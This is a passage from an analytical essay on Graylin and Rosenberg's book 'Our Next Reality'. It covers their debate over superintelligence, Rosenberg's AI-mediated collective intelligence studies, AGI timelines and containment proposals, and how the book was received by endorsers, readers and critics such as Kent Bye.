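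The 2026 experiment on group agreement is a small test of his claim that AI can imitate people without being like them. AI agents replayed human discussions, and those using reasoning models came no closer to the human pattern than those using ordinary chat models. The experiment measured agreement rather than kindness, but its result doesn't support the idea that AI becomes more like us as it gets better at reasoning.

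Rosenberg makes the stronger case overall, even though he doesn't show that a superintelligence would harm people. He only has to show that nobody can count on its goodwill, and Graylin's reasons for hoping for that goodwill don't justify relying on it.

### Collective superintelligence

Rosenberg would instead make groups of people smarter, so that human values remain part of how decisions are made. *Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes the method his company, Unanimous AI, has developed. Conversation works best among four to seven people. In larger groups, each person gets less time to speak and waits longer for a turn, and beyond about 15 or 20 people the discussion becomes a presentation.

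Schools of fish solve a similar problem. Each fish reacts only to its neighbours, but the neighbourhoods overlap, so news of a predator spreads quickly through the whole school. People can't follow several conversations at once, so Rosenberg uses AI to create the overlap. The software divides a large group into small ones and puts an AI agent in each. The agent picks out the main points of the discussion and passes them to agents in other groups, which raise them there. The agents add no information of their own.

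Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) gave this system an intelligence test in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, a study by Unanimous AI with a co-author from Carnegie Mellon University. Each question shows a pattern with a missing piece and eight possible answers. Groups of about 35 paid participants, split into seven subgroups of five, had four minutes to discuss each question by text. The software estimated from the chat how strongly people supported each answer and chose the one with the most support.

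The groups got 80.5% of the questions right. Another 35 people who took the test alone averaged 45.7%, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points. The groups scored 1.87 standard deviations above that average, which equals an IQ of 128 on a scale where the average is 100 and each standard deviation is 15 points. The researchers also simulated a vote by drawing random sets of answers from the people who had worked alone. This got 64.1% right, equal to an IQ of 115.

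That is a large improvement, but the study doesn't show that the AI agents caused it. The simulated voters never talked to anyone, so the groups could have done better because they talked in fives, because the agents carried ideas between subgroups, or because of how the software judged support. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with small groups that talked without the agents.

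A newer result is less striking. Unanimous AI (2026) announced that teams of 25 to 30 people using its system had correctly predicted 31 of 50 basketball games (62%), compared with 55% for the betting market Polymarket. The bets included a points handicap that gave each bet a roughly even chance of winning. Someone flipping a coin would get at least 31 right about 6% of the time.

Graylin objected that there is a limit to how well people can perform together. He agreed that 100 good chess players might together beat a human master, but said that even a million masters would lose to a modern chess program, because people can think only so fast and so far ahead, and they get tired.

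Neither the intelligence test nor the basketball predictions answers his argument, because both compare groups with individuals, votes or markets, not with a strong AI. In his 2025 chapter, Rosenberg tries to address this by adding a second kind of agent that supplies facts and analysis, so that people and AI together might outperform either alone. In an early trial, groups of 25 baseball fans with such agents reached the 73rd percentile in a fantasy sports contest, which is respectable but far from superhuman. If AI becomes as superior to people as chess programs are, human advice may only make its answers worse.

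But government, unlike chess, has no fixed goal. A superintelligence could be far better than people at working out the effects of a tax without having any authority to decide who should pay it. Rosenberg's proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to keep people in charge of such choices than as a way to match AI in intelligence. He makes this argument himself when he warns that managers may defer to AI on decisions that call for human values.

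Even then, putting people inside a system doesn't guarantee that it serves them. The economist Glen Weyl, in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), argues that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligent, because they can do things no individual can. Rosenberg trusts corporations least of all, though they consist of people. His system also depends on AI agents that select which arguments to pass from group to group. Whoever controlled those agents could influence the whole discussion without the participants noticing.

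### How soon, and what to do

In February 2024 Graylin thought AGI was fairly likely by the end of the decade. He noted that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date from about 2050 to about 2030 in only two years. Rosenberg was instead predicting when an AI would be aware of itself and have its own intentions, which he put a decade or two away, between 2034 and 2044. He thought this looked closer than it was because people easily mistake today's systems for conscious beings.

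At the end of 2026, Graylin's date for AGI no longer looks optimistic. He also told Bye that AGI would very soon become superintelligence, and that people wouldn't have years to manage the change. If both predictions are right, superintelligence would arrive during the phase, one of his three, in which AI is still supposed to be a tool. There would then be no four decades in which AI acts as a patron and society gradually learns to live without jobs.

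Rosenberg wants governments to control and contain superintelligence as they do nuclear weapons, to buy time. The comparison conveys how serious he thinks the danger is, but AI would be harder to contain. A nuclear weapon requires rare material and large plants that inspectors can look for. Training an advanced AI also takes large facilities, but anyone who steals a copy of the trained system can run it on far less equipment.

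Graylin agrees that companies and countries are moving too fast. He thinks everyone loses if one of them wins, because the winner will be tempted to use AI for its own benefit. He proposes that the best researchers from China, the United States, Britain, India and elsewhere pool their computing power, build a single AGI and share the results with everyone. He calls this an Apollo project, in contrast to a Manhattan Project to make bombs. The comparison is odd for a plan to end a race, because the United States ran Apollo to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon.

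A shared project would weaken the motive to cut corners, which containment alone wouldn't do. But it would put everything into one system, with no rival to check it if its alignment failed. That system would also have to pass through the immature stage that Graylin fears most. The two plans could work together, with containment stopping everyone else while the shared project proceeded slowly. Either plan would need the United States and China to agree before one of them had a decisive lead. By Graylin's date, they have three or four years to do so.

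## How the book was received

Professional critics paid *Our Next Reality* little attention. Library Journal seems to have published the only trade review, and most other published opinions come from people who endorsed the book or from readers who rated it online. The most detailed criticism is by the podcaster Kent Bye.

### Endorsements

The publisher's page prints endorsements under the heading "Reviews" without naming the endorsers. The bookshop Abbey's does name them, and they include the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Dava Newman, director of the MIT Media Lab. Some of this praise had appeared in Unanimous AI's *Our Next Reality Press Release* (2024), two months before the e-book came out.

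Several endorsers had ties to the book or its writers. Neal Stephenson wrote the foreword. Tom Furness and Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE competitions, contributed sections, and Furness also ran the laboratory where Graylin first learned about VR. Rosenberg's own page also includes praise from David Baltaxe, the president of Rosenberg's company. Gillam's profile of Graylin also came from a connected source, the university department where Graylin had studied.

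Kurzweil and Diamandis also had a stake in the argument. Both have written for years that technology will bring abundance, and Bye says the book's recommended reading includes works by both.

Most of the endorsements praise the book's balance. The editor and futurist Kevin Kelly said more specifically that it had "lots of stuff about immersive tech I had not heard before". Technology journalists from CNET and ZDNet, whom the publisher doesn't list as contributors, also praised it. But endorsers rarely mention what they disagree with, and none did here.

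### Readers

By May 2026, Goodreads users had given the book 169 ratings, averaging about 4.4 out of 5. Of these, 114 were five stars and eight were one star. The average on Fable, a smaller reading app, was 3.5, but Fable doesn't show how many ratings this is based on.

The Goodreads average may overstate how much readers liked the book. Of the 30 reviews on its main page, 17 were posted in less than three weeks, starting six weeks after the hardcover came out. Two of them, posted a day apart, both call the book a user-friendly summer read that will help people "reboot", mention its "tidbits" and statistics, and say the authors are making the future as well as describing it. The shared wording suggests a common source, though it doesn't prove that anyone organised the reviews. Another reviewer disclosed being a friend of Graylin's from his university laboratory.

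The harshest reader, reviewing the book on Fable, wrote, "If this book was satire, it would be hilarious." This reader thought the book described one harm after another and then relied on regulation to prevent them, although regulation had failed to prevent the harms of phones and the internet. The reader also found no explanation of who would pay for "abundanism", the book's name for the economic system that would follow capitalism. In interviews, Graylin was also vague about how to fund a basic income.

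Another Fable reader praised Rosenberg's passages on agency but found repeated sentences and references still marked "TBC please supply". This reader also noted that the chapter on art had no contribution from a digital artist, although other chapters included outside experts. Both readers complained that the colour graphs were useless in black and white. The unreadable graphs and unfinished references matter because the publisher calls the book a "data-driven debate", and these faults prevent readers from checking some of the data.

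Some advance readers in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* found the book too technical or too much like a textbook. One gave up about a fifth of the way through and doubted that consumers would want the world it described, or pay for it. Headset sales since then partly support this doubt. Another reader objected to the assumption that technology is unstoppable.

A third NetGalley reader challenged Rosenberg's warning that AI trained on AI output could get worse, "like making a photocopy of a photocopy of a photocopy". The reader replied that training on AI-generated data had improved results, which Graylin also argued in his interview with Bye. The two claims could both be right, because a company can select good AI output to train on, while Rosenberg was worried about unselected AI output filling the culture. The reader accepted his larger point that this could distort human culture.

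Readers also disagreed about the book's treatment of China. The same NetGalley reader was glad that the authors weren't hostile to the country. A Goodreads reader was impressed enough to buy a headset halfway through the book, but thought Graylin criticised the United States freely and China hardly at all.

### Library Journal

John Napp reviewed the book for Library Journal, which helps librarians choose what to buy. He warned that the book contained complicated technical and philosophical ideas but concluded that general readers, researchers and technology professionals would find it thought-provoking.

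Napp wrote that Graylin and Rosenberg consider fears of hostile AI, like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to be overblown, and that they expect a conscious AI to become compassionate and not to see humans as a threat. This is roughly Graylin's view, but Rosenberg believes almost the opposite.

The reviewer never mentions that the book is a debate, so a librarian relying on the review would expect Graylin and Rosenberg to both be optimists. The review also leaves out Graylin's fear of immature AI.

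### Bye's review

Bye reviewed the book in an introductory essay and closing remarks published with the Voices of VR interview. He recommended it and liked how much Graylin and Rosenberg drew on their own experience. He thought it was best on what AI and XR could soon do together in fields such as education and medicine, but that it went "off the rails" when it reached superintelligence.

Rosenberg and Graylin gave examples of these near-term uses in the interview. Rosenberg described a doctor whose glasses contain a medically trained AI that watches the examination and points out something the doctor may have missed. A similar assistant might tell an engineer on a building site to check a weld. Graylin imagined a tutor in a headset that adapts lessons to one child and perhaps uses brain signals to tell whether the child is paying attention. He thought a child taught this way could finish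 high school by age 10.

Even these claims need checking. Graylin said that research shows one-to-one tutoring improves learning by "two orders of magnitude", or a hundredfold. He was probably thinking of the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that the average tutored student scored two standard deviations above the average in an ordinary class, a very large effect but far less than a hundredfold. Still, a school can test claims about a tutor within a year, which nobody can yet do for claims about a benevolent superintelligence.

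Bye mainly objects that Graylin uses an imagined future to justify choices made now. A decision about technology that might be fair in a society where everyone has a basic income can, in today's economy, make a few companies rich and leave other people without work. Bye thinks this reasoning puts the interests of possible future people ahead of those of people alive today.

Bye complained that AI companies train their systems on artists' work without permission and then compete with the artists for jobs. Graylin answered that all artists learn from earlier work, and that people would need a safety net "whether or not IP rights are protected". Artists with a safety net could worry less about copyright, but Graylin's answer doesn't help them until governments provide one.

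Bye also accused Graylin of technological solutionism, the belief that technology can solve political or economic problems. He pointed out that culture, law and markets shape a technology as much as its design does. A superintelligence could work out a good way to share wealth, but the people who own most of it might refuse.

He also criticized the debate format. He liked having two sides, and cited the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that one person can't fully pursue truth and guard against error at the same time. But he thought two people couldn't represent the range of possible futures, or all the people who would live in them. This is a fair criticism, especially because Graylin and Rosenberg agree on so much. Both believe that AGI and the metaverse are coming, so neither has a reason to question that belief.

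The most important view Bye found missing from the book is that AGI may never arrive. He also mentioned Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who had argued that current language models are "doomed" because their errors accumulate. These models write one small piece of text at a time, and each piece could lead away from a correct answer. If the chance of a fatal error were 1% per word, a 100-word answer would be right about 37% of the time and a 1,000-word answer almost never.

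This calculation assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. Coding agents often can, because they run a program, see it fail and fix it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described supervising Anthropic's Claude as it translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. That would have been impossible if errors had accumulated uncorrected. This removes one reason for thinking that language models can't do long and complicated work, though it doesn't prove that AGI will arrive.

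### The TESCREAL charge

Bye connected the book's ideas about superintelligence to a group of beliefs that the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru call TESCREAL. The letters stand for:

- **Transhumanism:** using technology to improve human bodies and minds.
- **Extropianism:** an especially optimistic early form of transhumanism.
- **Singularitarianism:** the belief that superintelligence will bring sudden and enormous change.
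- **Cosmism:** the hope of spreading intelligent life through space.
- **Rationalism:** a movement that tries to improve how people reason, with a strong interest in AI.
- **Effective altruism:** using evidence to find the ways of doing the most good.
- **Longtermism:** giving great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

In a passage Bye quoted, Torres argues that these beliefs share a vision of a technological utopia with radical abundance, immortality and trillions of "post-human" beings among the stars. Building a superintelligent AGI is supposed to be the most direct way to get there.

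Bye didn't accuse Graylin or Rosenberg of believing all of this. He thought both believed superintelligence is inevitable. He also saw in Graylin the dream of radical abundance, a strong attraction to rationalism and some hints of longtermism.

The comparison fits parts of Graylin's three-phase forecast very well, since the forecast includes an age of abundance and sending AI out to spread life through the galaxy. It fits Rosenberg much less well, because he expects superintelligence but doesn't welcome it.

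The longtermist label is also too broad to help much in judging Graylin's ideas. It covers both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to stop it, and an idea can be right whatever movement it came from. The label doesn't describe Graylin's politics very well either, because he wants governments to support workers who lose their jobs in the next few years. Bye's objection about who pays for the future Graylin describes is stronger without it.

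### The authors' replies

Bye added the TESCREAL criticism in his commentary, so neither author answered it in the interview. They did respond there to his doubts about techno-utopianism and AGI. Rosenberg had already said that both authors' views were more mixed than their roles in the book suggested.

Graylin accepted that he might seem like a techno-utopian, but said that much of what Rosenberg warned about would happen first. He expected the world to "get darker before it gets brighter", because people tend not to act until a danger is imminent. He hoped that describing the risks early would help people avoid some of them.

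This is a good answer to the charge that Graylin is naive, but it makes Bye's question about fairness more pressing. If things will get worse before they get better, some people will live through the bad period without seeing the good one.

Bye questioned the authors' shared view that AGI was coming and raised the possibility that it might never arrive. Rosenberg replied only that he and Graylin both thought it was coming soon, which repeated the view Bye had questioned without giving evidence for it. Graylin cited the Metaculus forecasts, which were relevant evidence. Bye remained undecided, though he thought the book made a compelling case for what would follow if AGI did arrive.

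### Is it hype?

Bye made a broader attack during the June 2025 panel, where he said he was trying to represent the arguments of *The AI Con*, a book by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They argue that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since the 1950s, and that grouping unrelated technologies under it makes each seem more capable than it is. In their view, language models reproduce the structure of language without understanding its meaning.

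Bye added that people who say AI will destroy or save humanity are all advertising its power, while companies use data taken without consent to gain more wealth and control.

Rosenberg agreed that people were deluded about AI, but thought they were also in denial about how powerful it was. He said AI systems surprised him every day. Graylin had read *The AI Con* and said it relied on studies that were two to five years old. He claimed that an AI agent could now do in ten minutes what would take a college graduate a month.

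Bye disagreed that the criticism was out of date. He said that AI developers tune their systems to raise benchmark scores, and that outsiders can't evaluate the results properly without seeing the training data. Leslie Shannon, also on the panel, doubted that language models could produce anything original, because they learn from what people have already written.

By the end of 2026, Graylin and Rosenberg have clearly won the argument about capability. Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) discusses AI solutions to what she calls the two big open problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best option among many. One of the proofs has passed a computer check. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the AI can't have copied the solutions from its training data. That also answers Shannon's doubt about originality, at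 least in mathematics.

Graylin's claim about the college graduate was still too sweeping. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and analysis. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, and the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts. Chatbots also still make factual errors. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), NPR reported a test in which 14% of chatbots' October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated.

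Rosenberg's argument about manipulation doesn't depend on whether these systems understand anything, which is a harder question. A system that can persuade people is dangerous when someone misuses it, even if it understands nothing.

Bye's complaints about consent and power matter more as AI becomes more capable. Its owners gain more from data they took without asking, and it becomes harder for anyone else to refuse their terms. On the panel, Graylin agreed that a few companies or people already wanted to be "emperors".
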